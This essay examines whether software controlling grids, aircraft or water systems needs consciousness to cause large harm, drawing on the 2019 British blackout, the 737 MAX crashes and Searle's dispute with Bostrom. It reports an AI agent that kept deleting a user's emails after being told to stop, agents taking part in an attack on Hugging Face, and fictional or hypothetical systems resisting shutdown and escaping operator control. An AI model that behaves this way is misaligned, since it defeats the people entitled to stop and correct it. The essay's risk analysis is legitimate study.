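# Whether an AI running critical systems must be sentient to cause large harm

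## The claim and the terms it depends on

Software controls power grids, railways, stock exchanges, some weapons and a growing share of public administration. The idea that such software might one day act against the people who depend on it is old, and in fiction the machine usually becomes conscious. A rival view holds that consciousness is irrelevant because a program can do great harm without feeling or wanting anything, and perhaps without being intelligent. On this view, it also does not matter whether the program is "real" artificial intelligence (AI). The view is harder to assess than to state because it combines several claims and because people use its key words differently.

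A program that runs a power grid might disconnect a city without anyone ordering it to. What would someone need to know about the program to judge how dangerous it is?

Something close to this happened in Great Britain in 2019. *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020) is the official account from the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee, in which government, the regulator and the industry plan for such events. Lightning struck a transmission line at 16:52, and generators with a combined output of at least 2,000 megawatts (MW) disconnected from the network almost at once. The system operator had about 1,000 MW in reserve. When generators supply less power than customers use, the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal 50 cycles a second, or hertz (Hz). At 48.8 Hz, automatic relays cut off roughly 900 MW of demand, leaving over a million customers without power.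 All of them had power again within 45 minutes.

Relays disconnected those customers automatically, without anyone selecting them that afternoon. Years before, engineers had divided demand into nine blocks and set the frequency at which each block's relays would open. The rules did not require network companies to spare essential services, and two hospitals lost their supply this way, though their backup power started. In Scotland, one company had entered a wrong setting, so its equipment disconnected 22 MW that should have stayed on until the frequency fell to 48.5 Hz, and the customers affected could not tell that their outage came from an error.

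The disconnection also protected the network, since a frequency that keeps falling can bring all of it down. According to *What is Under Frequency Load Shedding?* by NL Hydro, a Canadian utility, it disconnects blocks of customers in the same way five to eight times a year on the island of Newfoundland, rarely for more than half an hour. So the fact that a program disconnected a city is weak evidence that it caused large harm.

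A more useful term is *control authority*, the range of commands the program can carry out without a person's approval. A program that can open every switch has more control authority than a relay that can open only one. The *time to stop* runs from the first harmful action to the moment people halt it. A *fallback* is a manual or simpler way of keeping the service going when the usual control fails. It also matters what else might fail at the same moment. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several supposedly independent parts fail together because they share a component, a design or an input. In 2019, for example, two classes of Thameslink train shut themselves down when the grid frequency dropped, and some needed an engineer on site to restart them; E3C counted 371 cancelled services. When a program's decisions affect people directly, as when it stops a pension, *contestability*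 matters too. This is a person's practical ability to challenge the decision and have someone correct it.

A mind may still be relevant, although none of these questions mentions one. An engineer who closes a relay's switch by hand can expect it to stay closed while the frequency holds. But if the program had disconnected the city to achieve some goal, it might look for another way to achieve that goal.

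### How a controller works

A *critical system* is one whose failure quickly endangers many lives or stops services that a society depends on. Garrett's *A World Run on Algorithms?*, a July 2013 paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued that power, water, food and finance already ran on algorithms, and that a failure in energy would spread to most of the others. Garrett listed the causes as failure, breakdown, hacking and sabotage, and did not include machines with plans of their own.

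In such a system, the *controller* is the part that reads measurements and issues commands to equipment, accounts or officials. However complex it is, it repeats the same cycle of measuring, working out a response and sending a command, and each command changes what it measures next.

The relay of 2019 is about as small as a controller gets: read the frequency, compare it with a stored number, open a switch. A richer example runs all day on the North American grid, where the normal frequency is 60 Hz. Engineers can learn its workings from NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference text from the body that sets reliability standards there. Each area of the grid has a balancing authority, which has to match its generation to its customers' demand plus whatever power it has agreed to buy or sell. Typically every two to six seconds, its computers collect readings of the frequency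 and of the power crossing the area's borders. From these they compute one figure in megawatts, the area control error (ACE). Leaving out small corrections for faulty meters and drifting clocks, the formula is:

ACE = (actual net flow − scheduled net flow) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Flow out of the area counts as positive and flow in as negative. B is a negative number that measures how much help the area must provide to the wider grid for each tenth of a hertz the frequency deviates.

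In NERC's example, an area has bought 300 MW, but 310 MW is flowing in. The frequency is 60.01 Hz and B is −50. The flow term is −310 − (−300), or −10 MW, and the frequency term is 10 × (−50) × 0.01, or −5 MW. Subtracting the second from the first gives an ACE of −5 MW, so the area should be generating 5 MW more. A frequency above 60 Hz would by itself call for less generation, but the shortfall in the area's own supply is larger. Software of this type normally responds to a negative ACE by signalling generators to raise their output.

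The controller acts only on those few quantities, which include frequency and flow but no measure of the patients in a hospital ward. Parts of the loop also run too fast for people to follow. The governors on individual generators, which work much like cruise control in a car, respond within milliseconds to seconds, before an operator could. How long it takes to stop a fault at that speed depends on what engineers set up beforehand.

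### Three kinds of software in the loop

The working-out step in the middle of the cycle can be done in very different ways, and the method affects how much authority it is sensible to grant. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives guidance on this. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies, and the nine come from seven countries. "Operational technology" means programmable equipment that acts on the physical world.

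*Fixed rules* are instructions a programmer writes in advance, setting out what happens under which conditions. The British relays and most industrial safety shut-offs work this way. Engineers let this equipment act on its own, even to black out a district, mainly because they can inspect every threshold before switching it on. Inspection can still miss errors, as it did in the Scottish case.

A *learned model* gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules a person wrote. An algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit past examples. According to CISA and its partners, such models are used mostly near the equipment, where they predict when a generator will need repair or flag odd readings for an operator. Some local controllers already run small ones to balance loads or hold a machine in a known safe state. When a plant changes its process, the model may face conditions absent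 from its training data and become less accurate. The agencies therefore want operators to set thresholds at which control reverts to a system without AI.

A *language-model agent* is a language model, trained to produce text, that is connected to tools and run in a loop so that it can carry out multi-step tasks. Language models usually have some randomness built in, so the same input can produce different outputs, and they can also produce plausible falsehoods. CISA and its partners say that utilities use language models mainly in their business offices, often on data exported from the plant. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". More generally, they advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

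That advice is voluntary and covers industrial plants. Elsewhere, people give agents much more control. Fortune (2026) reported that an AI agent used by Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave as intended, began deleting her emails in bulk, although she had told it not to act without her approval. It continued despite repeated instructions to stop, until she shut it down. Her instruction to wait for approval was text for the model to process, and it did not remove the agent's ability to delete emails. For safety purposes, the agent's control authority had included her whole inbox from the start.

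### Words for minds and machines

Five terms do most of the work in arguments about such cases.

*Consciousness* is having subjective experience, so that there is something it is like to be the system. *Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. It is narrower than consciousness, because a creature could conceivably experience colours without ever enjoying or minding anything. *Intelligence* is the ability to find effective means to ends across varied tasks, whether or not the system feels anything. *Agency* is selecting actions for their expected effects, so that behaviour changes when those effects change. *Autonomy* is operating without human direction.

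Adult humans have all of these properties, which is probably why people so easily confuse one with another, but other things can have some without the rest. A newborn baby has sentience with very little intelligence, since it feels hunger and comfort but can do almost nothing about either. A chess program finds better moves than any human player, and there is no good reason to think that it minds losing. It lacks intelligence in the full sense because its ability covers only one game, but it has a limited form of agency within that game. If the rules changed so that the player who lost the queen won, a program that searched ahead under the new rules would start giving its queen away. A timer that waters a lawn at six every morning, even in the rain, has autonomy but none of the other properties.

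The British relays belong in the same category as the timer. Some of the districts they cut off contained small generators, and the system operator's simulations suggest that about 550 MW of generation was also lost when the grid needed it. The disconnection scheme most likely caused this loss, though E3C left open the possibility of another, unidentified mechanism. The relays responded to the frequency reading, regardless of how their switching affected local generation.

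The balancing software is harder to classify. It continually corrects its errors, but a system can do that without choosing its commands for their effects. If someone crossed the wires so that a signal to raise output lowered it, a simple correcting loop would respond to the growing shortfall by sending the same signal more strongly. A system that chose its commands for their effects would reverse them once it detected the change. Researchers have proposed formal tests of agency for such borderline cases.

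### What "authentic AI" might mean

"Authentic AI" is a loose phrase for a machine that has real understanding or aims of its own, rather than one that only appears to. Someone who says a system is not authentic AI may mean that it has no subjective experience, that its intelligence is shallow because it relies on patterns and fails on unfamiliar problems, or that it has no agency and only carries out what people put into it. A system could meet one of these standards and not another, so two people can disagree about the label while agreeing on every fact about the machine.

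The same confusion appears in public discussion under other names. In July 2026 some 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. After describing the attack, PBS asked whether AI agents were now conscious, reported that experts differ, and then turned to online comparisons with Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, as an example of a machine that surpasses human *intelligence*, which is a different question from consciousness. In comments on the same attack published by the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, Ann Dooms, a professor there, attributed the danger to the reckless habits of companies racing each other, among other things, and not to "supposedly sentient AI". Even if she is right, it remains an open question whether the agents were pursuing a goal. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, speaking to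 National Geographic, set aside the idea of a threshold beyond which machines are sentient; he expects machine intelligence to keep developing unevenly.

An essay that Edge published comes closest to the view examined here. Its author argues that "mindless machines" can wreak havoc, through flaws in their programming or through the aims of their programmers. The essay uses "mindless" to mean three things: free from the distractions of conscious thought, unable to understand context, and unable to question one's own actions. The author adds that machines will go on doing their programmers' bidding. This last claim is the easiest to test, and what Yue's agent did in her inbox already counts against a simple reading of it, though it doesn't show whether the agent was conscious.

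### The three claims

With the terms apart, the view divides into three claims, each stronger than the one before.

1. A system without sentience can do large harm.
2. A system without agency can do large harm too.
3. Whether a system is authentic AI therefore has no bearing on practical risk.

The strength of the claim depends partly on what "large" means. A utility would consider it large if a million customers lost power for 45 minutes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook survey of the field, reserves "catastrophic" for harms that reach about a tenth of the world's population. A claim that holds for harm on the scale of a blackout might not hold for harm on that scale.

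To refute the claim about sentience, an opponent would have to find a way of causing large harm that only a feeling system could use, and then show that no other way could cause as much. The claim about agency leaves fewer ways to cause harm, because a system without agency does not look for ways around safeguards or wait for a chance to evade them. Any large harm it does must come from its position, its speed, its connections or the people who use it. Grey and Segerie's categories of risk differ in how much they depend on the system's agency. They define misalignment as a system's pursuit of goals that conflict with what people intended, which puts something like agency into the definition. In misuse, the intent belongs to a person. Systemic risks arise from the way AI becomes part of economies and institutions, and do not require any single system to behave badly.

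The "therefore" in the claim about practical risk needs support. People who have never smoked also get lung cancer, but that does not mean smoking has no bearing on the disease. Likewise, even if harm can occur without sentience or agency, either property might still make harm more likely or harder to stop, or call for a different remedy. Defenders of the claim have to argue that once we know what a system can do and what it has authority over, facts about its inner nature add nothing useful. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, comes close to this argument in a remark that Grey and Segerie quote: "whether you call it intelligent or not, it can obviously solve problems". His remark is about intelligence, and a defender would need to make the same case separately for sentience and for agency.

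## What it means for a machine to turn against people

People who fear losing control of critical systems often say that a machine might "turn against" its users. The phrase suggests a change of loyalty, as when a guard dog bites its owner. But people also use it for machines that have broken down or that did exactly what someone told them to. These three cases have different causes and need different remedies.

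### Five ways to lose the water supply

Suppose software runs a city's water pumps, and one morning the taps run dry because the software has switched the pumps off. This could have happened in at least five ways.

In a *malfunction*, a part breaks. For example, a pressure sensor jams at its highest reading, and the software stops the pumps as it would if the pipes were full. A working sensor would have prevented the harm, as would a second sensor and a check that the two agree.

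In a *bad instruction* failure, every part works, and the software carries out an order that nobody should have given. For example, a manager tells it to keep the pumps off whenever electricity costs more than a certain price but forgets to set a minimum water pressure, and the price stays high all day. To prevent this, someone would have had to write a better instruction or notice the gap in this one. The wrong relay setting that a company entered in Scotland before the 2019 blackout is another example.

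Software can also cause harm through an *unforeseen strategy*. Suppose a city asks its software to reduce leaks. The software compares the predicted results of thousands of possible plans and gives the best score to one that empties the pipes, since empty pipes don't leak. This differs from a bad instruction only in how hard the result is to predict. A careful reader of the pricing rule could have predicted a dry day, but to predict this plan, a person would have had to search the options about as widely as the program did. Careful wording is therefore less useful here than testing the program in simulation or limiting its control of the pumps so that no plan can stop them all.

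In a case of capture, an intruder steals an operator's password and orders the pumps off. The software works properly and carries out the order as if it came from the operator. Either better security or a rule that no single login can stop all the pumps would have prevented the harm.

In a case of contrary aim, the operators order the pumps back on, but the software keeps them off because this serves an aim it is pursuing, and it finds ways around their attempts to overrule it. The order was already clear, so a clearer one would not help. Preventing this would have required either software without that aim or a way to stop the software that it could not block, such as a hand-operated switch.

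Only a contrary aim fits the phrase "turning against people", and it requires agency, because the system has to choose its actions for their effects. Malfunction, bad instruction and capture don't require agency. Even a simple relay can break, run on a wrong setting or be controlled by an intruder. None of the five involves hatred, so all of them remain possible even if the philosopher John Searle is right that real malice requires a conscious mind.

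Behaviour alone may not show which kind of failure has occurred. When Summer Yue's AI agent kept deleting her emails after she told it to stop, it appeared to have a contrary aim, but a fault in how it processed her messages could have looked the same to her. Testers could investigate by blocking such an agent's usual method and seeing whether it looks for another.

### The sorcerer's apprentice, HAL and Skynet

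Two older tales fit the scheme fairly easily. Wiener (1960) used both in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* to explain what worried him about machines. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water, cannot stop it, and nearly drowns before his master returns. The broom does what the boy ordered, so this is a bad instruction. The boy would have been safe if he had learned the charm to stop the broom before he started it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation when machinery kills his son. This is an unforeseen strategy, because the wish was harmless and the damage came from how the magic granted it.

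HAL 9000, the computer in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is harder to classify. HAL runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter, stops cooperating with the astronauts and turns off the life support of some of them. According to *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* (Stone, 2025), the film planted the idea that machines will become too intelligent and too human-like to control. Arthur C. Clarke's novels give a more ordinary explanation of HAL's actions. HAL's purpose was to handle information without distorting it, but the mission's planners also ordered it to hide the real reason for the voyage from the two astronauts who were awake. Killing the crew would resolve this conflict because HAL would no longer have to deceive anyone.

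On this account, the trouble began with a bad pair of instructions, which HAL could not carry out together. Killing the crew was an unforeseen way to satisfy both. When the surviving astronaut orders HAL to let him back into the ship and it refuses, HAL has an aim contrary to *his* instructions, though perhaps not to those of the planners on Earth. So how we classify HAL depends partly on whose instructions count. The planners could easily have prevented the killings by telling the astronauts the truth.

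Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* films, comes closest to having an aim purely opposed to people's. It attacks humanity to preserve itself when people try to switch it off. Rewording its orders at that point would have been useless. Its makers would have had to keep the missiles out of its reach or build a shutdown mechanism it could not resist. Yet its self-preservation could have come from an ordinary order to defend itself against anything that threatened to disable it, since that order would also cover operators trying to switch it off.

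The stories may also influence real systems. Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence in people and machines, told Stone that language models may sometimes act unethically because they role-play tales of rogue AI from their training data. She asked what difference the role-playing makes to the outcome for us. It may make no difference to a victim, but it matters to a developer, because removing the stories from the training data might help if they are the cause but would not affect an aim that arose in some other way.

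### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote *Cybernetics*, a book about control and communication in living things and machines. In his 1960 article in *Science*, he attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. Many people concluded from this belief that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

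Wiener's main objection was that even if people can eventually understand everything a machine does, they may not understand it until long after the machine has finished. An off switch helps only if the operator knows when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who has healthy muscles but falls over because he cannot sense the position of his limbs. He also imagined a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. Its owner might go bankrupt over unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it starts, Wiener wrote, its purpose had better be "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

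Wiener's bottle factory is an example of bad instruction, and he used war and games as examples of unforeseen strategies. He warned that commanders might train a machine on war games whose rules for winning did not match what their country wanted. The machine might then win on points at the cost of national survival. As evidence that machines can surprise their makers, he cited a checkers program that could learn to beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

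Arthur Samuel, who had written such a program at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out only what has been put into it, apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them under rules the programmer specified.

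Samuel's reply rules out fewer kinds of harm than it appears to. He made an exception for malfunction. His principle would also lead us to expect harm from bad instructions, since a foolish order produces foolish results. Wiener had made the same point in 1949, in a draft for the New York Times quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, when he predicted that machines would do what people ask rather than what they ought to ask. An intruder who takes control of a machine can give it intentions just as its owner can. Harm from an unforeseen strategy also remains possible. Such a strategy may count as a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, but a programmer can be the source of a strategy without having foreseen it.

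Samuel's reply rules out a will with no source in what people did, but not an aim that follows from the programmer's original goal and then conflicts with a later order. For example, a program cannot finish its task after someone switches it off, so staying on could become a subsidiary intention. Wiener made a related point in a comparison with slavery. He wrote that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together.

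Samuel's account of his own program supports Wiener on speed. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reported Samuel's explanation that the program regularly beat him because it completed in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years, though it used no technique beyond human understanding. Samuel meant this to be reassuring, but if people need years to repeat an analysis, they cannot check it before the machine acts on it.

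Wiener and Samuel agreed more than their exchange suggests. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) quoted Wiener's view that the danger in machines came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from an independent will. Samuel thought this was still true and complained that people who shared Wiener's later fears were blaming computers for human failings.

Samuel's claim that a machine could do nothing until someone had shown it how to proceed fits learned models less well. People supply the learning procedure and the examples, but not the behaviour that results. Samuel allowed for one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. According to Burck, he put the chance of building one at about the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. He was thinking of a copy of the brain's wiring,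 but nobody had to copy a brain to make today's language models, which are artificial neural networks that learn from examples.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two air crashes show how much a simple program can look like an opponent. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to offset their effect on handling. MCAS monitored a reading of the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing loses lift if this angle becomes too steep. If the reading was too high while the flaps were in and the autopilot was off, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

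Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta at about 06:20 local time on 29 October 2018 with a faulty sensor on its left side. At one point the left sensor gave an angle of 18 degrees and the right one gave −3. From 06:25:27, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, the crew used electric trim to move it back, and a few seconds later MCAS started again. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, lists 21 rounds of this in just over five minutes.

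The crew kept the aircraft under control until the captain asked the first officer to take over at 23:30:48. From 23:31:00, the automatic system trimmed the nose down four times, for 23 seconds in total, while the first officer trimmed it up for about ten seconds. He also pulled back on the control column with a force that reached 93 pounds. The stabiliser moved from 5.4 units to 0.3, where zero is fully nose-down. The flight data recorder stopped at 23:31:54, and all 189 people on board died.

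On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees just after take-off, while the right one peaked at 15.3. MCAS pushed the nose down twice. The pilots then almost certainly used the cut-out switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric trim. MCAS commanded nose-down trim a third time about five seconds after the captain had last trimmed the nose up, but the stabiliser did not move.

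However, the switches had left the stabiliser at a nose-down setting, and the pilots had to pull with up to 110 pounds of force to hold the nose up. Electric trim stayed cut out until 05:43:11. The crew then trimmed the nose up, and about five seconds after they stopped, MCAS acted for the fourth time. The recorders stopped 23 seconds later. All 157 people on board died, bringing the deaths in the two crashes to 346.

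MCAS repeatedly countered the crews' commands, but it had no model of the pilots and no goal that their actions could frustrate. It responded to the angle reading, and it could start again a few seconds after the pilots stopped trimming. The resulting record of trim movements might look like two pilots fighting over the aircraft, but nothing in the sequence on either flight requires an aim to explain it. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS took no other action when its third command had no effect. That is only weak evidence that it had no aim, because it controlled nothing except the stabiliser.

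The harm began with wrong sensor readings, but sensors do fail, and the more serious fault was in the instructions. Engineers had designed MCAS to act on one sensor and to keep acting for as long as that sensor gave a high reading. Under the changes Boeing announced afterwards, MCAS acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to an erroneous reading, and cannot push harder than a pilot can overcome with the control column. These are sensible remedies for a bad instruction. A system that had its own aim of pushing the nose down would require more safeguards, because it might look for another way to do it.

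Investigators disagree about the pilots' part in the second crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported that the French and US accident agencies accuse the Ethiopian bureau of ignoring or suppressing information from both flight recorders. Some participants in the inquiry think that pilot performance played a larger role than the final report indicates. If they are right, the pilots might have prevented the crash by acting differently, but that has no bearing on whether MCAS was hostile.

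### Trust and reliance

Saying that a machine turned against its users also implies that it betrayed them. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that betrayal is possible only where there is trust, which she distinguished from reliance. We rely on something when we plan around how it will behave, and we trust someone when we also depend on their good will. Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

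On this view, the pilots relied on the aircraft's software and trusted the people who designed and approved it. Those people did give grounds for a charge of betrayal. FlightGlobal reported that the Indonesian inquiry found that neither the flight crew manuals nor crew training covered MCAS. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, "a lack of transparency" from its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator.

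Mark Ryan extended this reasoning to AI in *In AI We Trust* (2020). He argued that an AI system has no emotions and cannot bear responsibility for what it does, so people can rely on it but cannot trust it in the full sense. He thought calling such systems trustworthy also draws responsibility away from the people who develop and use them.

C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) that to trust something is to rely on it while no longer asking whether it is reliable, as a climber does with a rope. People can trust a search engine or an online calendar in this way, and they can feel betrayed when it fails, much as they can feel betrayed by their own memory. This describes everyday life with automation well, but a thing can betray people in this sense without turning against them, as a rope can even though it has no aims.

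His account also suggests that people who have stopped questioning a system take longer to notice that it has gone wrong, and therefore longer to stop it. Wiener had the same worry about the operator who has a switch but doesn't know when to use it.

### Is obedience more dangerous than rebellion?

*The HAL dilemma* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that the most dangerous AI is one that "obeys too well", not one that rebels. It is hard to say exactly what we want, and AI systems pursue the goals people give them relentlessly and on a large scale, so any gap between the stated goal and the intended one can do great damage. On this reading, HAL killed the crew by following its mission, whereas Skynet rebelled to preserve itself. Whether either was conscious doesn't matter, because in both cases the harm came from an objective without limits.

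The paper presents three real examples as "perfect execution of programmed objectives", in one sentence each. High-frequency trading programs triggered a sudden market crash. YouTube's recommendation system promoted controversy and misinformation because they kept people watching. Military simulations suggest that drones may disable their communication links if the links interfere with a mission.

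Not all of these examples show obedience. In the 2010 flash crash, each program may have followed its owner's rules, but nobody had given the market as a whole any instructions. The YouTube example is a better case of obedience. If the system promoted misinformation because its target was to keep people watching, it met that target in a way its designers may not have foreseen.

A drone that cuts its link can no longer receive an order to stop, so it stays faithful to the mission only by escaping the people in charge of it. Most commanders would call that disobedience, so the drone example supports the opposite conclusion. The evidence for the example is also doubtful. It resembles a story that US Air Force colonel Tucker Hamilton told in 2023 about a simulated drone that attacked its operator and then the communication tower. He later said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment,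 not a simulation anyone had run.

The argument depends on using "obedience" in two senses. A machine can obey the words of its first instruction, like the genie in the Brookings essay that grants wishes literally, or it can obey people, which includes stopping when they tell it to. HAL obeys only in the first sense, if at all. The same is true of the essay's examples of an AI that removes regulators to raise profits or removes people who stand in its way. The AI may start with a badly chosen goal, but it ends up defying someone with the authority to say no.

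The 737 MAX would have been a stronger example than any of the three. MCAS did what it was programmed to do with the readings it received, and 346 people died. So the author is right that a machine can do terrible harm without rebelling, and that waiting for signs of consciousness would mean ignoring this kind of harm. Capture strengthens the case, because an intruder who gets the password can control a machine that obeys whoever holds it.

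None of this shows that obedience is *more* dangerous. Showing that would require comparing how often each kind of failure happens, how much harm it does and how easily people can stop it, which the essay does not do. Bad instructions are common, but people can usually correct them once they notice the problem. Systems with aims contrary to their instructions may be much rarer, but they may resist correction. The Brookings author allows for this when discussing circuit breakers, the rules that halt trading when prices move too fast. The author calls the trading programs of the flash crash "mindless" but writes that a more capable AI could learn to avoid setting the breakers off. Such an AI would be harder to stop because it had escaped control.

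## Whether large harm requires consciousness

The two 737 MAX crashes show that software without conscious experience can kill hundreds of people, since nobody seriously supposes that MCAS felt anything. A sceptic could accept this and still doubt that it holds for much larger harms. A machine able to outmanoeuvre a whole society would be very different from a program that reads one sensor, and perhaps it would have to be conscious. Answering this doubt requires a general argument, not another example of a simple program causing an accident.

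The argument is about consciousness, and if it succeeds it also covers the narrower notion of sentience.

### The argument step by step

1. The harm a controller does through a critical system depends on the commands it issues.
2. Those commands depend on what it computes from its readings and instructions.
3. None of the computation needed for harmful commands requires experience.
4. So a controller does not have to be conscious to do harm through a critical system.

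The premise about commands is hard to deny. If the software stops the pumps, the taps run dry whether or not the software feels anything. Some harms depend on what people believe about a machine's feelings, as when someone gives up their friends for a chatbot, but those harms don't come from controlling pumps or power lines.

The premise about computation needs a small correction, because a broken part can send a command that no program computed. Such a fault can also cause harm without experience. It would be a more serious problem for the argument if an experience could change a command the electronics would otherwise have sent, but engineers explain what computers do without assuming that this happens.

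Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. The conclusion as worded requires only a weak version of it, that *some* harmful commands can come from computation without conscious experience, and a relay is enough to prove that. To conclude that a lack of consciousness puts no limit on the harm, someone would have to show that computation without conscious experience can produce every ability a harmful plan might require, including the ability to understand people well enough to deceive them.

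### A copy that feels nothing

In a thought experiment, two identical cities each have a controller running the power grid. One controller is conscious. The other is a copy that feels nothing but responds to every reading with the same command at the same moment. Both controllers disconnect the hospitals and ignore orders to reconnect them. The same number of patients die in each city, because both grids received the same commands. A hand-operated switch that could have prevented the deaths in one city would also have prevented them in the other.

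In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025) quotes a similar case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suppose you analyse a program and find that running it will destroy the human race. If you then learn that the program will also create a form of machine consciousness, Russell says this "makes absolutely no difference" to your prediction.

These cases show that if a machine's behaviour stays the same, whether it has experience makes no difference to the harm it does to people. They assume, rather than show, that a copy without experience is possible. Some philosophers and scientists think consciousness is a certain kind of information processing, so a copy that processes information in the same way would also be conscious. Others might think that experience does something no mechanism without it can do, in which case the copy would eventually behave differently.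 Both groups can fairly say that the thought experiment assumes the third premise.

A lookup table matches each input to a stored entry and reads out the response. In principle, a large enough table could hold a controller's response to every series of readings it might receive. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, argues that such a table is about as poor a candidate for consciousness as a system can be, since almost nothing happens inside it. Only theories that look at behaviour alone could count it as conscious, and he thinks these are untestable, trivial or in conflict with the evidence linking consciousness to brain activity. If he is right, intelligent behaviour without experience is possible in principle. But the table would be far too large to build, so the example doesn't show whether every machine that people could build would need experience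 to behave as intelligently.

### Searle's objection to Bostrom

John Searle thought consciousness mattered a great deal to how dangerous AI could be. In "What Your Computer Can't Know" (The New York Review of Books, October 2014), he reviewed two books, including *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had warned that a machine far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity while pursuing a goal of its own.

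Searle's reply drew on his Chinese room argument of 1980. He imagined himself in a room with a rulebook that told him how to answer questions in Chinese by matching symbols. His answers might satisfy a native speaker, but he would still understand no Chinese. He argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it too only manipulates symbols according to rules. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, allowed that a thinking machine might be made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes, for all we know, but he denied that running the right program would be enough to make it think.

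He objected that the machine Bostrom fears sets out to destroy us because of its own beliefs and desires, but these are real only in a conscious mind, and running a program does not make a computer conscious. He concluded that the computer has no motive for destroying us, and that the prospect of superintelligent machines rising up by themselves "is not a real danger". He added that, "literally speaking", such machines have no intelligence, autonomy or agency either.

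The last remark sounds strange because computers plainly do solve problems. The Hedgehog Review (2014) explains the distinction behind it. Searle separated things that exist regardless of what anyone thinks, such as mountains, from things that exist only because of people's attitudes, such as money. He put machine computation in the second group. On this view, a chess computer goes through electrical changes that people interpret as chess moves, but it does not literally play chess.

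Searle conceded that appropriate behaviour is enough for many purposes. If a computer can fly aeroplanes, drive cars and win at chess, he wrote, "who cares if it is totally nonconscious?" A computer that can fly an aeroplane can issue every command needed to crash it, so Searle accepts that computing those commands requires no experience. He also found it easy to imagine robots that a conscious person had programmed to kill everyone they recognised as human.

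Searle's view clearly allows malfunction, bad instruction and capture, three of the five ways to lose the water supply. It is hard to see how he could rule out a fourth, an unforeseen strategy, since a program that wins at chess finds moves its programmers did not expect. The fifth is a contrary aim. Searle would say that software which keeps the pumps off and works around the operators only behaves as if it had an aim, but the residents would still have no water.

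In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine summarizes Searle as saying that computers have no will and so pose no danger unless people misuse them, as people can misuse fire or nuclear reactions. That exception is too narrow, because fires and reactors also have no will, yet they cause unintended disasters through mistakes and broken parts.

Searle's argument does work against the fear that a machine will come to hate people and rebel. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, found four speakers whose reasoning followed the pattern of Skynet or Frankenstein. But it also found four whose reasoning started from the strangeness of AI minds, including the idea that a superintelligent AI need not be conscious, and Searle's argument does not apply to that reasoning.

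Someone can agree with Searle about minds and still worry about what machines do. Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle had also reviewed, complained about the review in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He agreed that digital systems cannot think or know, and described the technologies that outperform us in more and more tasks as "no cleverer than a toaster". He thought the pressing problem was what our surroundings are gradually enabling these technologies to achieve.

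### The replies to Searle

Bostrom's defenders mostly argued that Searle had answered a claim Bostrom did not make. In *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, pointed out that Bostrom calls his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", meaning that it does not specify whether the machine has experiences. In a footnote, Bostrom also sets aside whether such a machine could have true intentionality, the property of thoughts that makes them about something. According to MIRI, Searle mentions neither passage.

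Bostrom is concerned about a machine that gets better at planning, by generating and ranking possible series of actions, and at building models that predict what each series will lead to. Developers have commercial reasons to improve both abilities whether or not the machine feels anything. If the machine keeps carrying out the highest-ranked plan, it may treat people as obstacles or as a source of materials because plans that do so score better.

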